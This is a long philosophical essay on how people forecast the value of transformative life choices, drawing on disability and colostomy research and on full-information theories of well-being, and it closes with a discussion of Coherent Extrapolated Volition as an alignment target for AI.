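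Half of the happy group did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. This makes their ratings harder to interpret, although people can enjoy their lives and still not want doctors to prolong them. Despite these doubts, the survey shows that a good life with locked-in syndrome is possible, which many healthy people would not have guessed. Only 4 of the 59 patients who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed 39 patients for six years. According to a summary in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly three quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life, and those with the worst physical handicaps at the start fared no worse than the others. But this study could include only people who survived.

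None of these researchers knew how happy their patients had been before becoming ill. The psychologist Richard Lucas did, because he used national surveys in Germany and Britain that followed the same people from year to year. In the German survey, 679 people became disabled, and Lucas had data on them for an average of seven years before and seven years after. In the British survey, 272 people became disabled. Happiness in these groups fell by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. A fall of one standard deviation would take someone from the middle of the population to roughly the bottom sixth.

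Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt*, found more recovery, about 30% to 50% depending on the severity of the disability. If a disability initially lowers someone's life satisfaction by one point, they would still be 0.5 to 0.7 points below their earlier level after adapting. Both results are much less encouraging than those of the dialysis study. The difference may be partly due to measurement, since people can be in a good mood from hour to hour and still be less satisfied with their lives as a whole. Lucas's method is also better, for the same reason that longitudinal studies of parents are better than one-off surveys.

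People who become disabled may lose a job, income and friends, and have to learn new ways of doing almost everything. A child born deaf goes through none of this. An adult who is losing her hearing can therefore learn a good deal from Lucas's findings about what to expect, but we can infer little from them about a baby who has never heard.

People also sometimes overestimate how well they will do. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration*, people with spinal cord injuries expected their rating of their own health to improve by 0.16 on a 0-to-1 scale, but it improved by only 0.06. *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* (Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues, 2005) found that people in pain rated life with pain lower than people without pain did. The researchers had suspected that outsiders underestimate the severity of conditions they can't see. So parents can't correct their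 forecasts just by adding a fixed amount for adaptation.

### Asking someone who knows

Asking someone who has had an experience may be a better way to correct a forecast of it. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested this with 25 undergraduate women, who predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some saw his profile and photograph, while the others were told only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him (*Pleasure by Proxy*, Harvard Magazine, 2010). The second group predicted more accurately, with about half the error according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. In another experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them. Knowing how another student had reacted helped more than knowing about the evaluation itself. In both experiments,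 participants expected information about the man or the evaluation to be more useful than another person's reaction.

So the traveller at the durian stall was sensible to rely on her companion's verdict. Similarly, a healthy person who guessed that their mood on dialysis would match the patients' average of 0.70 would probably be much more accurate than one who guessed −0.38.

But a speed date is familiar, lasts five minutes, and doesn't change anyone's values. The women were also similar to one another. Gilbert believes that people react alike to most experiences, and told Harvard Magazine that if two strangers ranked every possible human experience, their lists would overlap by 99%. He accepts that another person's report is a poor guide when reactions vary widely. Paul made the same point about parenthood in discussing the Mystery Closet.

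Hearing parents who talk to Deaf adults can learn that a signing life is often happy. If they were choosing a cochlear implant because they thought their daughter would otherwise be miserable, they should reconsider. But they may also meet a teenager with an implant who loves music and is just as happy. A woman's report that she enjoyed a speed date mostly reflects the date, whereas the reports of a Deaf adult and the teenager also reflect what each has grown up to care about. So the parents could learn that each life is about equally good to the person living it and still not know which to choose for their daughter.

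### What a good mood leaves out

People with a disability can be happy and still want very much to be rid of it. A person with a colostomy has an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. Researchers asked colostomy patients to imagine they had 120 months to live and to say how many they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowels. The median answer was 18 months, or 15%, even though Loewenstein and Ubel report that the patients' moods were similar to other people's. Many dialysis patients have said they would give up more than half of their remaining years for healthy kidneys.

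These patients may be expecting health to bring more happiness than it would, as the dialysis patients did. Loewenstein and Ubel think this isn't the whole explanation, because people also care about what they can do and whether their lives have meaning, and they can lose some of this without being in a worse mood. When healthy people did the exercise about their past feelings, they rated life with a disability more highly, but they would still have given up about as much of their lives to avoid it. If Loewenstein and Ubel are right, a perfect forecast of a child's happiness would leave out something her parents have good reason to consider.

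This does not always count in favour of the implant. Hearing gives a child abilities that deaf children lack, but growing up in a Deaf community can give her a fluency in sign language and a sense of belonging that she might not get otherwise.

### Adaptive preferences

Some philosophers doubt that we should take people's contentment at face value, because it may reflect adaptive preferences, which people form when better options are out of reach. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. *Whom should we ask*, a review of arguments about who should rate health conditions, gives the more serious example of a slave who is happy and prefers slavery to freedom. Slavery still harms him. If Deaf people's contentment were like the slave's, hearing parents could give it little weight.

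The bioethicist Paul Menzel and his colleagues tried to separate good adaptation from bad. According to *In the Literature* (2005), they think we have reason to trust the ratings of patients who have learned new skills, taken up different activities or changed their goals. We have less reason to trust those who are in denial, have lost sight of what full health is like or have lowered their expectations. This distinction works for clear cases, but some people are hard to classify. If a runner loses the use of her legs and becomes devoted to chess, she has changed her goals, but a friend who still runs might say she has lowered her expectations.

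The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes makes a more basic objection. She argues that being disabled is a way of being different that doesn't by itself make someone worse off, although other people's treatment of them often does. Part of her evidence is that many disabled people say they value being disabled. Critics reply that these are adaptive preferences, which people form by making the best of a bad situation. But to call a preference adaptive in this sense, the critics must already believe that what the person prefers is worse than the alternative. We have plenty of independent reasons to believe that slavery is worse than freedom, but whether being disabled is worse than not being disabled is what is in dispute, so the critics are assuming their conclusion. Barnes points out that somebody could dismiss gay people's satisfaction with their lives in the same way, by saying that they had made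 the best of not being straight.

Barnes is right that adaptation alone is no reason to disbelieve disabled people. Hearing people have also grown up attached to the only life they know, and few would distrust their love of music for that reason. But her argument doesn't show that the testimony is correct. If disabled people would all report being content however bad their condition was, their reports would be no better evidence than the vampires'. In fact, 18 of the 65 locked-in patients said they were unhappy, and people in pain rated pain as worse than outsiders did. Because people do complain about some conditions, their contentment with others is real evidence.

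Whom to believe also matters in health policy. Health economists often measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year of full health as 1 and a year of illness as less. These values commonly come from surveys of the general public. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, points out that the public rates some conditions as worse than being dead. Extending the life of someone with such a condition then counts as a loss, even though most patients think their lives are well worth living.

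### Former patients

People who have lived both with and without a condition seem well placed to settle the disagreement. In *Misremembering colostomies*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 95 current colostomy patients, 100 former patients whose normal bowel function had been restored by surgery, and 567 members of the public. They asked how much of their lives people would give up to avoid having a colostomy. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and their answers were close to those of people who had never had one.

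Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients work out how they felt from a theory about what a colostomy must do to someone's life, rather than remembering it. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, women recalled their earlier quality of life as worse than they had reported at the time on seven of ten scales. On the scale for work and everyday activities, their average score was 72 out of 100 at the time and 41 from memory. But in *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures*, people who had had a hip or knee replaced remembered their earlier health quite accurately.

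The former colostomy patients may also be remembering correctly, and may really have had a worse time than current patients. Their colostomies were all reversible, whereas many current patients presumably have permanent ones. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed both kinds of patient for six months after surgery. On a scale from 1 to 7, life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 among patients with permanent colostomies and fell from 4.44 to 3.95 among those with reversible ones. The researchers suspect that people who hope to recover put off adapting. The study was small, with only 33 people giving ratings at both the beginning and the end. If it is right, though, former patients have experienced life with a colostomy but not life after adapting to one.

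Two people could agree about what each life is like and still disagree about how much the difference matters. *It must be awful for them* applies the theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from their present position. *Making Everyone's Preferences Count* (Mulligan, Baid and colleagues, 2026) found in a representative sample of Americans that people dislike losing health more than they like gaining it. If losses count double, a current patient might value getting rid of a colostomy at 10, while a former patient would value avoiding another one at 20. Neither has made a factual mistake, so more information wouldn't make them agree. Likewise, a hearing person considering deafness sees the loss of sound, while a Deaf person considering an implant may see the loss of a community.

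As a compromise, Nir Eyal proposes in *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* using former patients' ratings to correct those of current patients. Suppose current patients with a colostomy would give up 15% of their lives to be rid of it, which means they value life with it at 0.85, while former patients value it at 0.68. Current patients' ratings are then 1.25 times as high, so Eyal would divide them by 1.25 to remove what he sees as bias. He would apply the same correction to similar conditions that have no cure, lowering a rating of 0.9 to 0.72.

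Menzel (2020), in *Bias adjustment and the nature of health-state utility*, replies that former patients may be biased too. Their relief at being well could make them forget how far they had adapted, and because they chose treatment, they want to believe it was worth it. Mosquera (2021), in *The bias of adapted patients in practice*, adds that Eyal's formula can give counterintuitive results, and recommends looking at how individual patients' scores are distributed before correcting any averages.

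Menzel's best argument concerns incurable conditions. An incurable condition has no former patients, and everyone who lives with it for long has the chance to adapt. The corrected figure of 0.72 would be a prediction of what those people would think if they had been cured, and nobody living with the condition values their life with it at 0.72.

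## An adviser who has experienced every possible life

The former colostomy patients had lived both with and without a colostomy, but they may have misremembered life with one or never adapted to it. Several philosophers have tried to say what is good for a person by imagining an ideal adviser without these defects. The adviser is a version of that person who has experienced every life open to them, remembers each one perfectly and reasons without mistakes. Nobody could consult such an adviser, but if one is possible, there may be a fact about which transformative choice is better for someone.

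### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill proposed an early version of the idea in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Jeremy Bentham had held that a person's good consists in pleasure, and that only the amount matters. Mill thought some kinds of pleasure were better than others, and that people who had experienced two kinds could tell which was better. If all or nearly all of them clearly preferred one, apart from any feeling that they ought to, it was the better pleasure. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces later theories back to this test and states it more generally. If someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, then that option is better for them, whatever else is true of it.

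Mill concluded that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. If the fool disagrees, Mill argued, it is because he knows only his own side of the question, while Socrates knows both. Yet Socrates probably does not know the fool's side. He can spend an evening drinking and telling jokes, but he will spend it as a man who loves philosophy, and he may be bored for that reason. To find out what the evening is like for the fool, he might have to lose the abilities that made him a competent judge.

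Mill also relied on what most judges prefer, which may not suit everyone. Nearly everyone who has tried both sailing and chess might prefer sailing, but someone who gets badly seasick needs a judge who gets seasick too. Later philosophers therefore replaced Mill's panel with a better-informed version of the person in question.

### What a fully informed person would want

A full-information account says that what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. This avoids two problems that Sobel raises for the simpler view that whatever people actually want is good for them. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be miserable together. And someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want to try it, even though they would love it.

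Richard Brandt developed a psychological version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He imagined a person repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant information to mind at moments when it could change their desires, a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy". On his view, the desires that would survive this process are rational, and a person's good is what they would rationally want. Suppose a man avoids all dogs because one bit him when he was four. If he would lose this aversion by reminding himself how rarely dogs bite each time he met one, then the aversion is irrational and a life with dogs might be good for him.

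*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) shows how such accounts become more and more demanding. The person must know about more than one option, since another may be better, and must be able to understand what they learn. Even someone who knows everything about two films may not know how each would affect them, so perhaps they need to have seen both. By this reasoning, the informed self must have experienced every life open to the actual person.

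An adviser who had experienced every possible life would want very different things from the person being advised. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self would love a difficult problem to work on, but that hardly makes one good for the labourer. Conversely, a lost hiker needs a map, but her informed self has no use for one because she already knows the way.

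Peter Railton proposed a solution in two papers from 1986. In a passage quoted in Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, he gives a person, A, full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, which turns him into A+, and then asks what A+ "would want his nonidealized self A to want". The hiker's informed self would want the hiker to want a map, even though she doesn't want one herself.

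Railton's own example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk when clear liquids would help him more. Lonnie's informed self would want him to want clear liquids. Railton expected people to discover some of these interests by trial and error, as Zhuang (2025) explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. If Lonnie happens to drink something clear and feels better, he may come to want it whenever he is ill, without learning why it works.

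Lonnie's adviser has an easy job because they both want Lonnie to feel better, and the adviser just knows more about how to achieve that. Choosing between lives that would give Lonnie different aims is much harder.

### Lives that knowledge would spoil

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. The adviser could learn about a life either by receiving reports of it or by living it. Sobel thinks the adviser would have to live the lives rather than rely on reports, because some things can be learned only by experiencing them, much as Mary can't learn from lessons what red is like.

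But some experiences are possible only for people who haven't had certain others. Sobel's example is a first kiss. A person might have had theirs with any of several people, at a dance or at a bus stop. An adviser who has already been through a few of these possible kisses can go through another, but it won't be like a first kiss. More experience can't solve this, because the problem comes from the kisses she has already had.

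What a whole life feels like can depend on ignorance in the same way. Suppose Hanna, who is nineteen, has grown up in a secluded religious community with no televisions or phones and few visitors. She must decide whether to commit herself to it for life or move to a distant city. If she stays, she won't spend her evenings wondering what is on at the cinema. She will think of praying, farming and looking after her neighbours as simply how people live, not as a lifestyle she picked from many. An adviser who remembered sixty years in the city could learn the hymns and milk the cows, but her experience would be different.

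Knowing the other life would disrupt city life less, since many people in the city know what religion is like. But Hanna would arrive remembering only a childhood in the community, and an adviser who remembered sixty years of settled faith would find the city stranger than she would.

### One life after another

*Against utilitarianism*, a summary by the writer Gwern of Sobel's paper and the replies to it, distinguishes two designs for an adviser who lives the lives. In the "serial" design, she lives them in sequence and keeps her memories. Suppose that Hanna's adviser starts as Hanna is now, lives one life to its end, then returns to the age of nineteen and lives the other. As she lives each life, she gives it a value out of 10. With numbers invented for the purpose, the results might be:

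| | Value of the secluded life | Value of the city life | The adviser prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secluded life first | 8 | 5 | Secluded life |
| City life first | 3 | 7 | City life |

If the adviser lives in the secluded community first, she is content there. When she later lives in the city, her neighbours don't know her name, and they seem cold because she remembers people who sat up with her whenever she was ill. If she lives in the city first, she enjoys her work, her friends and her freedom. When she later lives in the community, she misses novels and silently argues with every sermon.

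So the adviser would tell Hanna to stay after one order and to leave after the other, even though the adviser has lived both lives in each case. Nothing about Hanna makes one order the correct one. The number of possible orders also grows quickly with the number of lives, and ten lives have more than 3.6 million.

Averaging over the orders reverses the ranking of Hanna's two options, because it includes lives she can't have. The secluded life would score 5.5 and the city life 6, so Hanna should leave. But the 3 and the 5 are the scores for entering the community after sixty years in the city and for the reverse, and she will never do either. Without those scores, the secluded life is ahead by 8 to 7.

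The philosopher Don Loeb, who criticized full-information accounts in 1995, thought repetition itself would affect the adviser's reactions. By her thousandth childhood she might be bored, bitter or indifferent, whatever that childhood was like.

Ice cream tasters have a similar difficulty on a small scale, since one flavour affects how the next one tastes. Sobel mentions some of their remedies, such as cleansing the palate between samples and varying the order. A glass of water may be enough to remove the taste of mint, but the adviser would have to forget a life to remove its effects.

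### Forgetting, then remembering everything

In the second design, the adviser has amnesia while she lives each life and recovers all her memories at the end. For Hanna, it would work like this:

1. The adviser starts as Hanna is at nineteen and lives the secluded life.
2. She forgets that life and becomes nineteen-year-old Hanna again.
3. She lives the city life.
4. She recovers her memories of both lives.
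5. She decides which life she wants the actual Hanna to want.

Amnesia solves several problems. The adviser can now experience each possible first kiss as her first. She lives the secluded life without knowing what she is missing and values it at 8, and she values the city life at 7, whichever she lives first. She can't get bored, since she never knows that she has been nineteen before.

Recommending the secluded life after step 3, because 8 is more than 7, would be using Bykvist's method of judging each life from the inside, which doesn't need an adviser to have any preferences of her own. It would also assume that an 8 means as much for a devout farmer as for a city-dweller, and the same problem arose with Marta and her vampire self. The adviser seemed to avoid this problem because she would know both lives and compare them from a single point of view.

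She has to find that point of view at step 4. In the community, she was certain that God heard her prayers, and this certainty did much to make her life good. In the city, she came to believe that nobody was listening. Now she remembers both convictions, but she can't hold both. If she no longer believes, she remembers her certainty as a former believer does. If her faith returns, her years in the city may look like a long distraction. The two lives still interfere with each other when she compares them, though no longer while she is living them.

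The order of events could matter here too, because if the memories return one life at a time, the first may influence her reaction to the second. Returning both at once would avoid this, but she would still need some set of convictions to respond with.

Connie Rosati made a related argument in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). In a review of it, Norlin (1995) contrasts choosing a flavour of ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Eating licorice ice cream doesn't change the tastes someone uses to judge peach, but a person who chooses one of the two lives will develop or suppress the sensibilities needed to appreciate the other. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

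Shemmer takes the argument to show that the adviser is impossible, because she would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time. That seems too strong. Nobody can be in love and completely over it at once, but people who have gone through both can often judge sensibly whether the affair was worth it. Norlin also thinks Rosati shows only that the adviser is very hard to imagine. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Gerald Beaulieu replied to Rosati that a good enough memory would let the adviser appreciate different viewpoints.

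An adviser with a superb memory could probably produce a ranking, but another with an equally good memory might produce a different one.

### Too many advisers

J. David Velleman had raised this difficulty against Brandt in 1988. No human being could know everything, so to imagine Hanna knowing everything, we also have to imagine her mind working differently, and it could differ in many ways. One fully informed Hanna might have memories so vivid that recalling a prayer revives her devotion. Another might recall both lives with a historian's detachment. Both know all the facts, but the first may want Hanna to stay and the second may want her to leave.

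The question of what Hanna would want if she knew everything may therefore have no single answer, just as what she would have been like if she'd had a brother depends on the brother.

Hanna could also be idealized at different ages. Sobel pointed out that a person's values change over time, so her informed self at nineteen might disagree with her informed self at fifty. A defender of the theory could insist that full information would make them agree, just as two people who disagree about which road is quicker usually stop disagreeing once they have timed both.

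Bykvist (2007) explains in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* why this won't always work. He imagines a philosopher who could teach at Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would come to prefer whichever life he chose. Information can change some preferences of this sort. A bachelor may want to marry only if he would still want to be married afterwards. If he learns that he wouldn't, he has no reason to go ahead.

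But a person's ideals apply even to futures in which she no longer holds them. Someone who wants to be honest doesn't want to become a liar, even if she would be content as one. Hanna's faith may be such an ideal, so if she learned that she would be a happy atheist in the city, she might well take it as a warning.

If informed versions of Hanna disagree, they could settle the matter among themselves. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests simulating versions of a person from different starting times and along different paths, then letting them vote and bargain in a kind of parliament. But the choice of which versions to include largely determines the result, as Pettigrew's weights do. If nine of the ten simulated paths pass through the city, the parliament will probably tell Hanna to leave, and if nine pass through the community, it will probably tell her to stay. We may not be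 able to use Hanna's present preferences to decide which versions to include.

A commenter on Gwern's summary has a better suggestion. If some equally good advisers recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for the person. The theory would then rank one life above another only when the advisers agree. They might all rank both of Hanna's options above spending sixty years in prison, without agreeing on which of the two is better. This makes the theory more believable, but it gives up a complete ranking, and the lives left unranked will often be the ones people find hardest to choose between.

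### Whether the adviser speaks for Hanna

Even if there were only one fully informed Hanna, the actual Hanna might wonder why she should follow that version's advice. Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but she may have none herself, so she might not care what an empathetic adviser wants. By the same reasoning, a woman who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

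Railton can deal with the pie example, because the adviser knows that the actual woman hates chocolate and so can want her to order something else. But this assumes that the adviser wants what is good for the woman. Shemmer points out that people often have other reasons for wanting someone to do something. John, for example, may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often only because John would like a clean path.

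The adviser may not be friendly. Gwern reports that Sobel suggested the difficulty of her choices might drive the adviser mad, or she might find the actual person so pathetic that she wished them dead.

The obvious remedy, requiring the adviser to be benevolent, makes the theory circular, because to be benevolent is to want what is good for someone, and that is what the theory is meant to explain. Shemmer finds the same circularity in subtler proposals. An adviser with a refined palate might want fine wine for herself but not for her actual self, who wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. Her advice is sensible, but it already relies on an idea of what makes a drink worth having for someone.

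A friend can give good advice without being able to define a good life, so the circularity doesn't matter to someone who only wants help with a decision. But it is a serious problem for Brandt's and Railton's more ambitious project of explaining a person's good in terms of what an informed person would want.

Shemmer suggests two requirements that don't mention benevolence. The adviser's recommendations must be reasonable, and she must be able to justify them to the actual person or at least to someone that person has good reason to trust. He imagines an informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and who wants the actual self to convert too. The actual self could reasonably refuse. The justification requirement would protect Hanna from an adviser who happened to lose her faith while living in the city. But it would also stop the adviser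 from acting on anything she could learn only by living there and couldn't justify to anyone else, and the reason for having her live the lives was to make such discoveries. Shemmer concludes that this account doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by a person's good.

Zhuang raises the same worry with the case of David, who is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. His informed self has become a music fan and wants him to go. If the actual David has no feeling for music, Zhuang argues, it is hard to see how his informed self's enthusiasm makes it good for him to go. Appealing to tastes David already has avoids this problem, but it makes his good depend on his present state of mind, and Railton wanted a standard independent of that.

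This makes it too hard for people to benefit from something new. A parent who tells a child "try it, you might like it" isn't asking the child to adopt someone else's values. As Sobel says, if you would like butter pecan ice cream once you tried it, that connects it to you as you are now. If David would enjoy the festival tonight, he has a reason to go, even if he has never cared about music. But if he would enjoy it only after ten years of training that changed what he wanted from life, we learn much less about him from the adviser's enthusiasm.

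According to Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the idea behind such theories is that the standards for judging a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own goals, which can include wanting to be different. Rosati objected that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives, even though people may hold ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can count the ideals among the motives. Suppose Hanna is timid but has always wished she were more adventurous. An adviser who had become adventurous would then represent one of Hanna's own motives, although the advice might frighten her. Beaulieu's reply doesn't help if Hanna thinks a taste for adventure is a temptation to resist.

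### Less demanding advisers

Many of these difficulties arise because the adviser has to know so much. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about a person's options. It could instead mean everything the person is capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept that version. Gwern quotes a similar suggestion from Mark Murphy, who thinks a theory that requires less information might escape both Rosati's and Sobel's criticisms.

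Brandt restricted the relevant information to what was available at the time. Loeb objected that limiting it to the science of a person's own day makes their good depend too much on when they live. Many doctors in the 1840s blamed cholera on bad air. If the relevant information were limited to what they knew, clean water might have been no better for a Londoner than water from a contaminated pump.

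A limit based on what Hanna could understand avoids that result, since she could learn about germs. She could also spend a month in the city, talk to people who had left the community and read their letters. She would then know a good deal about both lives without having lived either to the end. But an adviser with this much information is just Hanna after a few months of careful research. The adviser's opinion would be well worth having, but Hanna couldn't learn from it whether to trust the values she has now or those she would acquire in the city.

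Gwern argues more broadly that Sobel's argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake, which would rule out every moral theory. For example, no general method can determine whether any given computer program will ever stop running, so a theory would fail if it had to settle a choice that depended on the answer. If we let the adviser make mistakes, she can have incomplete information and sometimes change her mind.

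This is reasonable if the adviser is only a way of finding out what is good for someone. But on Railton's theory, things are good for Hanna because her informed self would want her to want them. Sobel discusses the philosopher David Enoch's comparison with a watch. Putting in a fresh battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch would always be correct, however old the battery. Similarly, a fallible adviser can be wrong only if something other than her own verdict determines what is good for Hanna. That something could be the verdict of a perfect adviser, but then we would need to know which one.

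The task is also easier if the adviser compares only two lives at a time. She does this in a version by Stephen Campbell that Gwern describes, which uses a points system to deal with ties. Suppose a win earns 2 points and a tie earns 1. If she can't decide between life A and life B, or between B and C, but clearly rates A above C, then A gets 3 points, B gets 2 and C gets 1. This is a sensible order even though two of the three comparisons were ties.

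Comparing pairs is a good way to build a long ranking, but Hanna's adviser had trouble with even one pair. Campbell avoids that difficulty mainly by having his adviser judge how satisfying each life felt, rather than which one she would want Hanna to want. Advisers who relived the same lives would probably agree about how satisfying they felt. However, the colostomy patients seemed to care about more than their mood, so a ranking by satisfaction may leave out something that matters to people.

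Anton Tupa's reply removes the most problems. He argues that the adviser can judge a life without taking up the point of view of the person living it, and Gwern quotes his doubt that knowing what something is like is important for evaluating it. This fits the case of the traveller at the durian stall, who estimated well how much she would enjoy the fruit without knowing its taste. If accurate reports are enough, nobody needs to live lives in sequence or forget them. The adviser would need only a reliable record that Hanna would value the secluded life at 8 and the city life at 7.

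Sobel would object that such a record leaves out the revelations that come only with experience. But even if Tupa is right, Hanna can't tell from the record whose values she should use. One future Hanna would judge her life by a believer's values, and the other by the values of someone who had stopped believing.

### What survives

Sobel's later work is more sympathetic to informed desires than his 1994 paper might suggest. In 2009 he defended them against Enoch, who thinks that if people's desires determine what is good for them, there is no reason to prefer their informed desires to their actual ones. Sobel replied that when someone wants a thing only because they are mistaken about it, in a sense they don't want the thing as it really is. The woman wants to marry the man she imagines her sweetheart to be. Informing her is meant to give her what Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast,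 emotional as well as intellectual", so that her desire is for the actual marriage.

This is a good answer to Enoch, but it makes the older objections more important. Sobel concedes that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide a perfect forecast. He still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being available, but admitted that he had not removed all the legitimate concerns about them. Although he helped to show how hard it is to say which wants count, he has continued to believe that what is good for people depends on what they want, and in 2016 he published *From Valuing to Value: A Defense of Subjectivism*.

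His defence may not require an adviser who knows everything. Sobel notes that David Lewis's theory of value requires only that people imagine an option completely accurately, not that they know every truth. The adviser would then not need to know irrelevant facts, such as the number of bricks in each house Hanna might live in. But the adviser would still have to imagine the devout life and the city life accurately, then react to both.

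Whether an objection defeats the theory depends partly on what the theory is for. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* distinguishes theories of what is good from methods for finding out what to do. Loeb's complaint that an adviser would need many lifetimes to learn enough doesn't defeat a theory of what is good, because what is good doesn't depend on whether anyone can find it out. Nor does the possibility that she would get bored or go mad, which we could rule out by imagining a more robust mind.

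Loeb also argued that the laws of human psychology make such a mind impossible. Gwern answers that physics allows many kinds of mind, of which the human mind is only one. Gwern is probably right about that, but the answer strengthens Velleman's objection. If we are free to redesign Hanna's mind, there are even more possible versions of a fully informed Hanna, and even less reason to expect them to agree.

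Velleman's objection defeats the claim that full information determines a complete ranking of the lives open to a person. The advisers who disagree already have all the information, so a longer investigation or a better memory wouldn't settle the ranking. The circularity about benevolence is nearly as damaging to the claim that the theory explains what "good for Hanna" means. Informed preferences can be useful despite both objections. If the leader of Hanna's community were secretly stealing from its members, almost any informed version of her who cared about her at all would want her to know before she committed. These versions might still disagree about whether she should spend her life in an honest community.

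## An AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more

Hanna's informed advisers would probably all warn her about a thieving leader, even if they disagreed about how she should spend her life. That agreement might be enough for practical purposes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a similarly practical use of idealized wishes for all of humanity. He thinks that if people ever build an AI powerful enough to shape the future, it should first work out what humanity would want under better conditions, then act on whatever is clear enough.

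The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example of "indirect normativity". An AI's designers give it a way of finding values instead of a list of them, and leave much of the thinking to it. His reason for the indirect approach is that our present ideas about what is right, or even what is in our own interests, are probably deeply flawed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which sets out Yudkowsky's later thinking, imagines the ancient Greeks building an AI and telling it to promote glorious deaths in battle. A list of values written today might look just as bad to our descendants.

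### The clauses

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says that his "volition" is for box B, and that handing him box A wouldn't really help him. To extrapolate someone's volition is to work out what they would choose if they had changed in certain ways. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) involves four changes:

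- People "knew more". Fred would know where the diamond is.
- They "thought faster", which Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler method after another week's thought.
- They "were more the people we wished we were". Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so it isn't part of his volition.
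- They "had grown up farther together". People influence one another, so the AI shouldn't work out what each of them would become alone in a padded cell.

The remaining clauses limit what the AI does with the results. It should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and keep options open where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI should also leave out desires that people wouldn't want it to include, and replace the whole method if they would want that.

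Yudkowsky names three things that can make a volition hard to act on. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana once you had it but would complain if you didn't get it. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree with it, at a medium distance you would need a long education first, and at a long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

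All three should make the AI more reluctant to bring something about than to prevent something. Suppose that our very distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. (Before he finished the paper, he decided that these rules might belong to a later stage, because they could make the AI's first method too hard to replace.)

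### What "knew more" includes

Suppose Ravi, a piano tuner, has been blind from birth, and a new operation would let him see. He can't decide whether to have it. He is curious about sight, but he is proud of his ear and worries that he would come to care less about sound. Would a version of Ravi who "knew more" know what seeing is like?

Yudkowsky's paper doesn't settle this. Its only example of knowing more is knowing where a diamond is, which is an ordinary fact. Elsewhere, he describes the ideal as inserting new knowledge into your mind, having you think for a year, and checking your opinion after you had grown up for another fifty years. Those fifty years would include many new experiences, but they would come from growing up, which is a separate clause from knowing more. Arbital more specifically describes the added knowledge as "declarative facts and expected outcomes". If David Lewis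 was right that knowing what an experience is like is an ability, no number of declarative facts would give Ravi that ability. Arbital also describes a case where people know everything the AI knows, but that would help Ravi only if the AI knew what seeing is like.

If "knew more" doesn't include knowing what seeing is like, the informed Ravi knows how things turned out for other patients but still can't imagine seeing. That may not matter much, since the traveller at the durian stall chose well without being able to imagine the taste. But Ravi is still judging by the values of a man who has never seen.

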